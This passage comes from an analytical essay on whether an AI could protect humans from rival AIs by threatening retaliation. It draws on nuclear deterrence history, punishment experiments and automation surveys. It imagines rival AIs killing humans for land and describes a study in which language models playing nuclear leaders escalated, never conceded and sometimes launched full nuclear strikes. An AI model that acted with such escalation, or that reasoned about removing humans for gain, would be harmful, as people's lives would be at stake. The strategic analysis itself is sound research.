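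If punishing were worth only 600 to each of the four, no one would do it alone, even though their total benefit of 2,400 would be well above the cost. They would have to agree to share the cost and make sure that nobody backed out. If everyone is dead, punishing is worth nothing to any of them, so sharing the cost would not make it worthwhile.

The protectors could put their weapons under joint control and agree beforehand how to vote on using them. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies such a coalition with four members. Each member is more likely to vote for retaliation after a real attack than after a false alarm, and the coalition retaliates if enough members vote for it. The table applies Aambø's formula to the simplest case, in which every member has one vote and votes to retaliate after 80% of real attacks and 30% of false alarms.

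| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.8% | 76% |
| 2 of 4 | 97% | 35% |
| 3 of 4 | 82% | 8% |
| 4 of 4 | 41% | 0.8% |
| One member decides alone | 80% | 30% |

Requiring three votes is better on both counts than letting one member decide. In Aambø's simulations, equal votes usually worked best, votes weighted by factors such as the quality of a member's intelligence worked almost as well, and control by one member worked worst. A simple majority usually gave the best balance between making threats believable and avoiding false alarms.

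However, Aambø assumes that members vote honestly and judge independently. Protectors that share sensors would make the same mistakes, which would remove much of the advantage of voting. Members might also vote against retaliation to save resources. The model assumes a fixed chance that each member votes to retaliate and leaves out whether members would still want to retaliate after the attack.

That makes a majority rule risky when no humans survive. Suppose that only members that want revenge would then vote to retaliate, and the rival thinks each of the four has a 1% chance of wanting it. If one vote is enough, the chance of retaliation is about 4%, which easily deters a rival that would gain 1 from attacking and lose 1,000 from retaliation. If three votes are needed, the chance is about four in a million, and the threat fails. The protectors could require a majority while people are still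 alive and a single vote if everyone is dead. A false alarm about the death of every human should also be easier to rule out than one about a damaged field.

### Total loss and partial loss

The table shows when each reason to retaliate would still apply.

| Reason to retaliate | Some humans survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|
| To protect whoever is left | Yes, if more attacks are possible and the rival has some doubt about the protector | No, unless the protector has something else to protect |
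| An automatic machine or disclosed program | Yes, if the rival can check it | Yes, if the rival can check it |
| The threat was a good policy (Gauthier's later view) | Yes, if the policy has paid off overall | Only if the policy has paid off and the punishment is small |
| A desire to punish | Yes | Yes, if the protector keeps the desire |
| Several AIs share the task | Yes, if they agree who pays | Only if a commitment or a desire to punish moves enough of them |

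The entry for protecting whoever is left might be too pessimistic. After humans died out, the protector might still want to deter attacks on other creatures it cares about, or on its own property. It might also be able to bring humans back from stored DNA or digital copies. The new people would need protection, so the rival could no longer remove the protector's reason to retaliate by killing everyone.

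A hidden refuge would work similarly and wouldn't depend on future technology. If a few thousand people lived somewhere the rival couldn't find, an attack on the farmland would leave survivors for the protector to defend. The rival would have to believe the refuge existed without learning where it was. The protector could perhaps arrange this by letting the rival see people leave but hiding which of several possible places they went to.

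## Evidence on threats made to protect someone else

No AI has yet had to decide whether to punish another AI for harming people. States have faced a similar decision for decades, and researchers have asked ordinary people and, more recently, language models about versions of it. The United States has the longest record. In the 1950s it began relying on nuclear threats to protect its allies, partly to save money.

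### Massive retaliation and flexible response

Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, explained the policy, which became known as massive retaliation, in a speech, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (1954). He put American security spending at more than $50 billion a year, with projected budget deficits of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. If the United States tried to meet every attack where it happened, it would have to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, on land, at sea and in the air. Dulles preferred to rely mainly on a large force that could retaliate at once, where and how the United States chose. He compared this to a town where people lock their doors but don't keep an armed guard in every home, because the police deter most burglars.

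A protector that relied on threats would hope for the same saving. But Dulles said local defence would always be important, and the United States kept troops abroad. His threats also did not cover every form of intervention. He warned that open aggression by the Chinese army in Indochina might have grave consequences elsewhere. China armed and advised the Vietnamese forces fighting the French but did not openly invade, and the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu surrendered four months after the speech.

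NATO, the alliance between North America and much of Western Europe, adopted a similar strategy in May 1957. Pedlow's *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969* describes a plan for an instant nuclear counteroffensive if general war broke out. Ordinary forces could deal with small incursions, but if the Soviet Union prolonged or widened one, NATO would use all its weapons and forces. The Dutch representative thought the plan ruled out limited war too categorically, but he eventually approved it.

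Five months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a type of rocket that could also carry a nuclear weapon to America. The Soviet Union still had as much to lose from American retaliation, but retaliating now put American cities at risk, so p, the probability of retaliation, looked lower. Cutler's *Draft Briefing Note for 364th NSC Meeting*, a 1958 paper for Eisenhower's National Security Council, predicted that allies would increasingly doubt that the United States would use its nuclear weapons for anyone but itself, and that the Soviet Union might grow bolder about limited attacks. Dulles had come to similar doubts. He told defence officials privately that year that the doctrine might hold the allies together for another year or two, but not much longer.

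In Paris in 1961, French president Charles de Gaulle told President Kennedy he thought the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961). Kennedy replied that losing Europe's people and resources would mean certain defeat for the United States, and that American troops were in Europe so that any attack there would automatically be an attack on America. De Gaulle said he believed him but still wanted to know at what point the United States would act, adding that in Kennedy's place he wouldn't know either.

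A threat of total war was also poorly suited to stopping small moves. From 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pressed the Western powers to give up their position in West Berlin, and he might only have blocked the roads. The allies drew up a range of responses, from land operations with one to four divisions to the use of a few low-yield nuclear weapons to show determination. Kennedy (1961) warned in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* that the free world could be "slowly nibbled away at the periphery" however strong America's strategic forces were. A rival could use the same salami tactics against humans.

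France opposed any change of strategy, but it left NATO's military command in 1966, and the other members adopted flexible response the following year. Under this strategy, NATO would first try to defeat an attack at the level of force the enemy had chosen. If that failed, it would escalate in steps, for example by opening another front or using a few nuclear weapons, with general nuclear war as the last resort. This required stronger conventional forces, so NATO lost some of the savings that had made massive retaliation attractive. The strategy lasted until 1991.

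The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, perhaps because it never wanted to, or perhaps because even a doubtful threat was enough to stop it. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, later estimated that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. His 5% fits the condition that p × L must be greater than G, because a nuclear war would have made L so large that even a small p could be enough. De Gaulle's disbelief therefore shows that the threat failed to reassure France, not that it failed to deter Moscow.

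Each of the five AIs in our example could do great damage to the others from the start, as the superpowers could after Sputnik. The protector also could not use one of Kennedy's best arguments, that the United States could not let its enemy take Western Europe's factories and soldiers, because losing humans would not make the protector any weaker.

### The debate in 2026

American officials are again arguing about how to protect allies at a risk Americans would accept. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech he gave as the Pentagon's head of policy, Colby (2026) asks how to defend important but not existential interests against nuclear-armed powers. The AI protector has the same problem with humans, whom it values but does not need for its own survival.

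Colby says it is "usually an illusion" that punishment offers a lot of leverage for little sacrifice, though this promise often makes it attractive. Punishment does not stop a determined enemy from taking territory, and it gives the enemy a reason to hurt Americans in return. He also thinks that a contest over who can bear more pain tends to favour the side that cares more about the outcome, which is probably the enemy in a war near its own territory.

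The first two objections apply directly to the protector, but the third depends on how much the rival stands to gain. By the earlier figures, the protector cares about humans a million times more than an ordinary rival cares about the humans' land. A rival in an industrial race, however, may care about the land 50 times more than the protector cares about the humans. Colby's argument about pain is therefore strongest in a race and weak outside one.

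Colby prefers to make the attack fail, by stopping the invaders from arriving or by cutting off their supplies. The attacker must then accept defeat or risk escalating. Colby would still use selective punishment after that, to persuade an enemy that cannot win to stop fighting. *The Incompleteness Theorem*, a response from the newsletter strategicsimplicity, says that unequal stakes allow an enemy to use the risk of nuclear war to keep the United States out of a conflict, or to force it to end one on bad terms.

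The United States expects its allies to provide much of this denial. An official statement in *Documentation 6.2* (2026) calls the American nuclear guarantee the backstop that allies need to invest in their own conventional defences. Humans could contribute little against a powerful AI, so a protecting AI would have to provide nearly all of the denial itself.

American officials also want smaller nuclear threats. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that a Pentagon review will recommend more options for limited nuclear use. Colby argued in August that using the existing strategic options could cause a catastrophe far out of proportion to the dispute, but that political leaders would more likely refuse to use them. The protector has the same reason to threaten attacks on a few power plants instead of a war.

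In Europe, doubts about the American guarantee have revived interest in a French one. President Emmanuel Macron announced early in 2026 that French nuclear aircraft could disperse across the continent, a policy he calls forward deterrence. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that France would face the same credibility problem it once saw in the United States. It is hard to see why France would risk Paris by striking St Petersburg to protect Tallinn or Warsaw. Macron also rejects flexible nuclear response, so France lacks smaller threats that would be easier to believe. When Kennedy asked de Gaulle in 1961 how France would convince the Germans that it would use its weapons for them, de Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic, implying that France's proximity made its promise more credible.

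These are arguments by officials and strategists, and no war has tested them. But they show that after seventy years, the leading practitioners of extended deterrence still consider its credibility an unsolved problem and now put more faith in deterrence by denial.

### How often such threats have worked

Political scientists have tried to measure how often threats made to protect another state succeed. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state seemed ready to attack another and a third state threatened to respond. The threat succeeded in 31 of them, or 57%. In his book *Extended Deterrence and the Prevention of War* (1988), Huth counted 34 successes in 58 cases from 1885 to 1984, or 59%.

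In Huth's cases, threats worked substantially more often when the defender had enough troops nearby, or could send them quickly, to contest the attack. Its capacity to win a long war mattered much less, and having nuclear weapons made no clear difference. The earlier study also found that threats worked more often when the defender traded heavily with the state it was protecting and had close military ties with it. Both results are discouraging for a protector that cannot defend humans directly and has no material interest in them.

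The counts depend on difficult judgements about what leaders intended. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined Huth and Russett's cases and argued that most were not clear examples of deterrence, for instance because the supposed attacker had no serious intention of attacking, so there was no attack for the threat to prevent.

Selection bias is a deeper problem. States rarely challenge a guarantee that they firmly believe, so the most effective threats never lead to a crisis and never enter the data. An attacker that does challenge a strong guarantee is likely to be unusually determined and unlikely to back down later. James Fearon, who reanalysed Huth and Russett's data in the 1990s, argued that factors that deter well in general can therefore look useless once a crisis has begun.

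Suppose there are 900 strong guarantees and 100 weak ones, and potential attackers challenge 1% of the strong guarantees and 40% of the weak ones. Suppose also, as in the table, that the few who challenge strong guarantees are harder to stop.

| | Strong guarantees | Weak guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 100 |
| Challenged | 9 | 40 |
| Attack goes ahead | 6 | 20 |
| Success rate among challenged guarantees | 33% | 50% |
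| Success rate among all guarantees | 99.3% | 80% |

Strong guarantees almost always held, but a researcher who studied only the 49 crises would find that they did worse than weak ones and that deterrence failed more than half the time. We can therefore learn little from Huth and Russett's 57% about how often a protector's threat would fail overall. The figure is more informative about what happens after a rival has begun preparing to attack, and a 40% chance of failure at that point would be terrible for humans.

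Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser avoided part of this problem in *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014) by comparing countries with and without nuclear-armed allies, whether or not anyone had challenged them. They found that countries with a defence pact with a nuclear state were less likely to become targets in violent disputes. Stationing the ally's nuclear weapons on their territory gave no clear extra protection. This suggests that a public promise can deter by itself, which is better news for the protector. But nuclear states choose their allies, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of countries they choose. Also, a state that breaks a pact may lose its other allies, whereas the protector might have no other promises to keep.

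### Putting something of one's own in the way

Kennedy's answer to de Gaulle relied on American soldiers in Europe. Even if there were too few of them to stop an invasion, they might deter one, because their deaths would draw the United States into the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. An AI could do the same by building some of its own computing centres among the farms, so that anyone attacking the humans would also be attacking the AI.

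Dan Reiter and Paul Poast dispute the idea in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). They argue that a government may decide not to fight a major war over a few dead soldiers. In Lebanon, for example, a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in 1983, and the United States withdrew its remaining marines from Beirut within four months. Reiter and Poast also argue that a small force cannot stop an attacker from quickly seizing what it wants and presenting everyone with a fait accompli. In survey experiments reported in *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found that having American troops in the path of an attack did little to increase Americans' support for fighting.

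Unlike a smaller force, one large enough to affect the battle can help stop an attack as well as give the protector a reason to respond. Huth's findings about local forces support this distinction. The survey evidence applies less to AIs, because they don't have to win over voters before they retaliate. An AI protector would at least value its own computing centres directly, and it would have others left to protect after an attack. Retaliation would then be ordinary self-defence, which a rival has less reason to doubt.

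But the rival might avoid the tripwire, for example by poisoning the crops and leaving every computer running. To prevent this, the protector would need to put at risk something that any attack on humans would damage, such as machines that depend on human workers or clean air. However, a protector that made itself this fragile would be weaker in every other conflict.

### People who pay to punish

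Bystanders' willingness to punish after the harm is done is easier to study in people than in states. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher studied it with a game in *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004). One player received 100 points, worth real money, and could share them with a second player who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend some of them to punish the first. Each point spent took three points from the first player. The third player gained nothing from punishing and would not meet the others again.

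Almost two thirds of the observers punished players who gave away less than half, and they punished harder the less was shared. Many people therefore want to punish on behalf of strangers, even when they gain nothing from it. But an observer would have had to spend 17 points to make keeping everything less profitable than sharing equally. The average observer spent slightly less, so keeping everything was still more profitable. In related games, victims who could punish for themselves punished much more harshly than bystanders did. Schelling saw the same difference between defending oneself and defending others.

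Later researchers have questioned how much the observers wanted to punish. Players in the original experiment decided in advance what they would do for each possible division. In *Do Humans Really Punish Altruistically?* (2013), Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough had people react to what they believed was actual unfair treatment. Victims punished, but witnesses did not, and witnesses seemed to feel more envy of the selfish player than anger. Further experiments suggested that people overestimate how angry they would be. Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand (2016) varied both the timing of the decision and the observer's wealth. Neither significantly affected punishment, which was associated with anger but not with envy. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006) found some costly punishment in all fifteen societies they studied, but the amount varied greatly between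 societies.

The selfish players in these games could not retaliate against whoever punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) allowed retaliation in a related game about contributing to a common fund. Players became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. The United States faced a similar problem once the Soviet Union could strike back.

For the protector, these experiments mostly show that a desire to punish on behalf of others can exist but can be weak. A weak desire might be enough for a small punishment, but we can learn little from people punishing a stranger over a few dollars about whether an AI would retaliate when that risks war with an equal. And if people can be wrong about how angry they would feel, an AI's statement that it would retaliate is poor evidence that it would.

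### Automatic threats

An automatic system would retaliate regardless of how the protector felt. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops but did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a second version, in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Half were told that Putin would decide whether to launch. The rest were told that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

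The first study, in September 2023, had 800 respondents. After the vague warning, 35% of them thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. This rose to 56% after an explicit nuclear threat, whether Putin or a computer would decide to launch. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. When the decision belonged to a computer rather than Putin, respondents put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11%.

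Schwartz and Horowitz suspected that their wording had exaggerated the difference, because it explicitly told respondents that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that statement for a second study of about 1,060 people in 2024 and a third of 117 members of Parliament. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made threats more believable or more effective, but the results were inconsistent.

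In the industrial race, the rival holds back only if it thinks its destruction is more than 5% likely, so an extra 12 percentage points could matter a great deal. Automation that raised the rival's estimate from 2% to 14% would deter it. Outside a race, a much less certain threat is enough to deter a rival, so automation adds risk for little benefit.

But in the experiment, the attacker makes the automatic threat. Russia attacks Estonia, which Britain has promised to help, and uses the threat to deter Britain. The threat made some British respondents less willing to defend Estonia. A rival could use the same method by taking the farmland and then connecting its weapons to sensors that would detect any move by the protector. The experiment is therefore direct evidence for the worry that binding threats help extortion, but only indirect evidence that they help protection.

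Such extortion may still be difficult. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz cite later research by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make such extortion easier and that states may be tempted to try it, though they consider it extremely dangerous and do not recommend it.

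There is no clear historical test, because the Soviet Dead Hand was only partly automatic. If it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership, it passed authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch. The survey also skips the hardest step, because participants are told that the machine works and is switched on. A rival would look for ways to disable it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could hack an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

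Members of the public, though not members of Parliament, thought an accidental launch was more likely with the automatic system. Explicit nuclear threats of either kind made the public see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to increase military spending. An AI rival might likewise respond to a protector's explicit threat by building more weapons.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

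A survey of British people can't show how an AI would react to a threat. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Some scenarios tested the credibility of an alliance, and backing down might lead other allies to defect. Others involved scarce resources, fear of a first strike or the survival of a government.

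Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Its options ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

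Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever made concessions or withdrew, even under severe pressure. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other credible, which is the result hardest to reconcile with deterrence theory. Each model seems to have responded to believable threats by acting first or more forcefully. If powerful AIs behaved this way, increasing p could bring on the attack it was meant to prevent.

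Deadlines changed how the models behaved. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a time limit. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with a time limit. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until a deadline brought defeat close, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. That model resembles the rival that is losing an industrial race and has little left to protect. A protector could therefore watch a rival behave peacefully for years and still misjudge what it would do once defeat was close.

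Twenty-one games are a small sample for such strong conclusions, especially when divided among several scenarios and three models. The rules also encouraged conflict. Every game produced a winner, and 18 of the 21 ended in a knockout, so a model had less to gain from a lasting peace than a real AI might. The models were playing human leaders, and lost nothing when their imaginary countries were destroyed. Their training data also included a great deal of fiction and history about such crises. Their developers have since replaced all three with more capable models, which may behave differently.

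The games also don't isolate the protector's decision to retaliate. A model in an alliance scenario had its own country and reputation to defend, so its retaliation could have been self-interested. To test the decision directly, researchers would have to let a model punish another for destroying something the first model cared about, when nothing was left to save and punishing would leave the first model significantly worse off.

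Payne's earlier work with Baptiste Alloui-Cros comes a little closer, because it examined how models respond to being cheated. Across nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. The models were responding to harm to themselves, which people punish more readily than harm to others. But the difference between the models suggests that a rival would need to know which model a protector was, and how its developers had trained it, to predict whether it would retaliate.

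## Does deterrence stay cheap as rivals grow stronger?

A protector that defends humans needs stronger defences as its rivals arm, but one that threatens retaliation only needs to be able to do a certain amount of damage. If a rival builds more weapons but its gain (G) and its estimate of the chance of punishment (p) stay the same, the protector threatening retaliation can keep its own forces the same size.

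In *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, Rothenberg (1967) described the Soviet Union as following a nuclear version of this policy, which he called finite deterrence. It had far fewer missiles than the United States, but enough to make an American first strike not worthwhile. In a 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, however, McNamara expected the Soviet Union to go from fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles that year to between 660 and 1,000 by 1971. He thought it was putting them in hardened, dispersed silos because it feared an American first strike.

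### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented figures. The number of weapons the protector needs is

weapons = L / (s × d × u).

L is the damage it must be able to do. s is the share of its weapons that would survive a first strike, d is the share of those surviving weapons that would get through the rival's defences, and u is the damage each weapon does if it gets through.

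Suppose the rival owns a million power plants. Clearing the farmland would gain it as much as one extra plant, and it thinks retaliation is slightly more than 1% likely, so the protector must be able to destroy 100 plants to deter it. Each weapon takes as many resources as a plant and destroys one plant. If half the weapons would survive a first strike and half of those would get through, the protector needs 400 weapons. A protector the size of the rival is willing to give up a thousandth of its resources for humans, or 1,000 plants' worth. That is enough for the weapons but not for defence, which would take 5,000 plants' worth.

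Now the rival grows a hundredfold, to 100 million plants, while the protector stays the same size.

| | Share surviving | Share getting through | Plants to destroy | Weapons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival grows | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100 | 400 |
| Both shares hold and G is fixed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100 | 400 |
| Each share falls tenfold | 1/20 | 1/20 | 100 | 40,000 |
| G grows a hundredfold | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
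| Each share falls tenfold and G grows | 1/20 | 1/20 | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |

If the rival can still spare a hundredth of its resources for an attack, the resources needed for defence also rise a hundredfold, to 500,000 plants' worth, which is half of everything the protector owns. Retaliation requires less to begin with, but 40,000 weapons would still take 40 times what the protector is willing to give, and four million would take more than it has.

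G, the rival's gain from killing humans, probably grows as the rival gets stronger. The fields and sunlight it would take from them stay the same, but waiting a month to spare humans delays everything the rival is building, and a rival building a hundred times as much loses a hundred times as much by waiting. Christiano thought that most of an AI's gain from killing humans would come from avoiding this delay.

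The protector may still not need to increase its threat as soon as the rival grows. If the rival's gain starts at one billionth of its resources instead of one millionth, a threat to destroy 100 plants is a thousand times larger than necessary, so the rival could grow a thousandfold before the protector had to threaten more.

A richer rival may also care less about losing each power plant, as a billionaire cares less than a student about losing $100. This need not weaken the threat, because the rival will also care less about gaining farmland. If growth makes every unit of resources worth a hundredth as much to the rival, G and L both fall to a hundredth of their former value, and pL is still greater than G. The threat weakens only if growth reduces L by a larger factor than G, for example because the rival has more power plants than it can use but still wants the Earth in particular.

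### How much damage the superpowers thought they needed

American planners had to choose a figure for L. In 1963 the budget director, Gordon, cited the Pentagon's test in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. It required that after a Soviet first strike, the United States still be able to destroy 150 cities, 30% of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry and the Soviet government. Planners called this "assured destruction". According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on a book by the former Pentagon analysts Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, the standard later settled at 20% to 25% of the population and half of industry. The damage planners thought sufficient did not rise as the Soviet Union grew stronger.

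Enthoven and Smith called that standard a judgement, and it partly reflected diminishing returns. Their office estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15% of the Soviet Union's population and destroy 59% of its industry. Another 100 would raise these figures only to 21% and 72%, since the most valuable targets would already have been destroyed.

British officials also disagreed about how much damage they had to threaten to deter an attack. *2012 Unacceptable Damage* (2021), a campaign group's history of British targeting, describes two standards that intelligence officials set in 1962, one of destroying five cities and the other of destroying twenty. In the late 1970s the foreign secretary, David Owen, thought a million deaths would be enough.

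A few hundred warheads could therefore do the damage, but the United States planned for many more. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that 400 were needed to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. His later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected an American force of 6,931 missile warheads for 1976, about 17 times as many. Some of these were meant for Soviet missiles and bases, but many were insurance against a Soviet first strike and Soviet missile defences. Although the damage the United States wanted to threaten stayed roughly constant, McNamara wrote that it had to keep adjusting its forces to offset changes in Soviet ones.

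Soviet factories and people were concentrated in cities, so each of the first few warheads could do enormous damage. The protector's first hundred weapons might each do less. If a rival spreads identical power plants evenly over a continent, the first weapon destroys no more than the thousandth does.

### Surviving a first strike

The share of weapons that survives can fall much faster than the rival grows. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, gives a formula for a state that keeps X missiles at Y sites. If an attacker spreads M missiles evenly over the sites, and each site has a chance P of surviving one of them, the expected number of surviving missiles is

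X × P^(M/Y).

Suppose the protector keeps 400 weapons, one at each of 400 sites that the rival can see, and each missile has an even chance of destroying the site it targets (P is one half). An attack with 400 missiles leaves 200 weapons on average. An attack with 4,000 leaves less than one, because each site has to survive ten missiles. An attack ten times larger therefore cuts the surviving share by a factor of about 500.

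The protector can recover most of this by building empty sites that the rival cannot tell from occupied ones. If the rival attacks with 40,000 missiles, the protector can hide its 400 weapons among 40,000 sites and again expect 200 to survive. If an empty site takes a hundredth of the resources of a weapon, the whole force takes about 800 plants' worth instead of 400, which is still within the protector's limit.

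McNamara's staff calculated how quickly America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles could become vulnerable to a Soviet attack. In a worst case that McNamara thought unlikely, the number of Soviet warheads able to threaten them would rise from 450 in 1970 to 2,225 in 1974, and the number of missiles surviving an attack would fall from 710 to 90. A fivefold increase in warheads would therefore cut the survivors almost eightfold. Under the strongest threat that American intelligence actually projected, about 470 missiles would survive in 1974. These figures exclude missiles on submarines.

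Submarines were expensive, but a larger Soviet missile attack would hardly have affected them. The table gives McNamara's estimates, in millions of dollars, of the ten-year cost of keeping 1,000 pounds of payload ready to use.

| | No attack | Light Soviet attack | Heavy Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II, in fixed silos | 6.2 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| Polaris A-3, on submarines | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

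If the attack grew heavier, a country that relied on silos would have paid nine times as much per surviving pound, while one that switched to submarines would have paid less than five times as much. A still heavier missile attack would have raised that second country's cost only slightly.

Schelling's paper has a similar example with simpler numbers. A state wants 50 missiles to survive an attack, so it plans to buy 100 at $1 each, expecting half to survive. Its enemy then invents a device that would destroy three quarters of them. The state could buy another 100 missiles, spending $200 in total. Or it could instead buy 50 completely safe missiles at $2.20 each, spending $110, only $10 more than it had planned.

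Switching also halves the force the state could use for a surprise attack, from 100 missiles to 50, so its enemy is better off too. That matters for a protector among four nervous rivals, who might see a large force of vulnerable weapons as preparation for a first strike. But small differences in price can instead favor vulnerable missiles. If missiles that are 75% vulnerable cost 53 cents each, the state saves $4 by buying 200 of them instead of 50 safe ones. It could retaliate just as strongly, but it could also attack first with four times as many missiles.

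Hiding or hardening weapons protects them only until an attacker learns how to find or destroy them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that more accurate weapons are undermining hardened silos, while better sensors make mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. They estimate that the chance of one American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo rose from roughly one in ten in 1985 to roughly four in five. If two warheads are fired at each silo, and each has an independent chance of destroying it, the share of silos that survive falls from 81% to 4% with no increase in the attacking force. The protector therefore has to plan for improvements in its rivals' technology as well as growth in their forces.

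Researchers are still working out how AI will affect the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that even very capable AI would struggle to find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher at once. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that attacks on the AI that armed forces rely on could affect the credibility of threats and the risk of escalation. There seems to be no public estimate of how much AI has changed the share of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack.

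A protector that needs to do little damage can tolerate heavy losses. If destroying one power plant is enough, and half the surviving weapons get through, the protector needs only two of its 400 weapons to survive to destroy one plant on average. To be safe, the rival would have to destroy nearly all 400 in a first strike.

### Getting through defences

Britain found that an enemy's defences could make even a small deterrent expensive to maintain. Both of the 1962 standards included Moscow, which the Soviet Union began to surround with interceptor missiles later in the decade. British submarines carried few missiles, so Britain could not just fire more. Instead, it modified its Polaris missiles under a programme called Chevaline, replacing one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys and other devices to help the others get past the interceptors.

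The original Polaris programme cost about £330 million in capital spending between 1963 and 1972, according to Hansard (1985), the record of British parliamentary debates. In Hansard (1982), a minister puts the cost of Chevaline at about £1,000 million, and Lord Jenkins replies that the original estimate was below £450 million. A later answer in Hansard gives about £1,030 million. Prices had risen roughly fourfold since the late 1960s, so Chevaline probably cost somewhat less than Polaris in real terms. Even so, Britain spent a large part of the force's original cost again without gaining any destructive power.

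Part of the trouble was that Britain had to develop Chevaline alone. When the government chose the American Trident D5 missile in 1982, a minister told Parliament that if Britain bought the older Trident C4 instead, it would have to pay alone for any response to better Soviet defences, as it had with Chevaline (Hansard, 1982). The United States spread the cost of such work over a much larger force. McNamara reported that it had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years developing ways to penetrate defences, while a full Soviet defence would cost $20 billion to $25 billion to build. A protector facing four rivals with four different kinds of defence might be more like Britain than the United States.

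Britain could also have chosen easier targets. RUSI's *Britain's Deterrent and the 'Moscow Criterion'* suggests that if Moscow's defences improve again, Britain may have to accept less certainty of hitting well-defended targets, or stop insisting on Moscow and consider others. But an enemy tends to defend what it values most, so easier targets usually mean a smaller L, which is a serious drawback for a government trying to deter a nuclear war. The protector, by contrast, only needs to destroy 100 power plants out of 100 million, and the rival can hardly defend them all.

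McNamara's estimates show how much this depends on L. He estimated what the Soviet Union would have to spend on mobile missiles to cancel out an American missile defence, and the amount depended on how many Americans the Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill.

| American deaths needed to deter | Soviet spending to offset $1 of American defence |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
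| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

McNamara was arguing against building the defence, and he warned that similar calculations in the memorandum were very sensitive to small changes in force levels. But the pattern makes sense. A defence that stops most missiles still lets a few through, so a state that needs to do only a little damage can make up for the defence by adding a few missiles, while a state that needs to do enormous damage has to defeat the defence almost everywhere. Outside an industrial race, the protector needs to threaten only a little damage. In a race, it may have to threaten a tenth of everything the rival owns, which would mean defeating the defence almost everywhere.

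Ratios like these are easy to misuse. Schelling mentions being asked whether he would buy a $100 nylon vest to protect himself from a five-cent bullet. The 2,000-to-one ratio doesn't make the vest a bad investment, since he would buy it if he valued his life. The useful question is whether his enemy should buy the bullet, knowing that he can respond with a vest. The enemy benefits if the bullet forces him to spend $100 on one.

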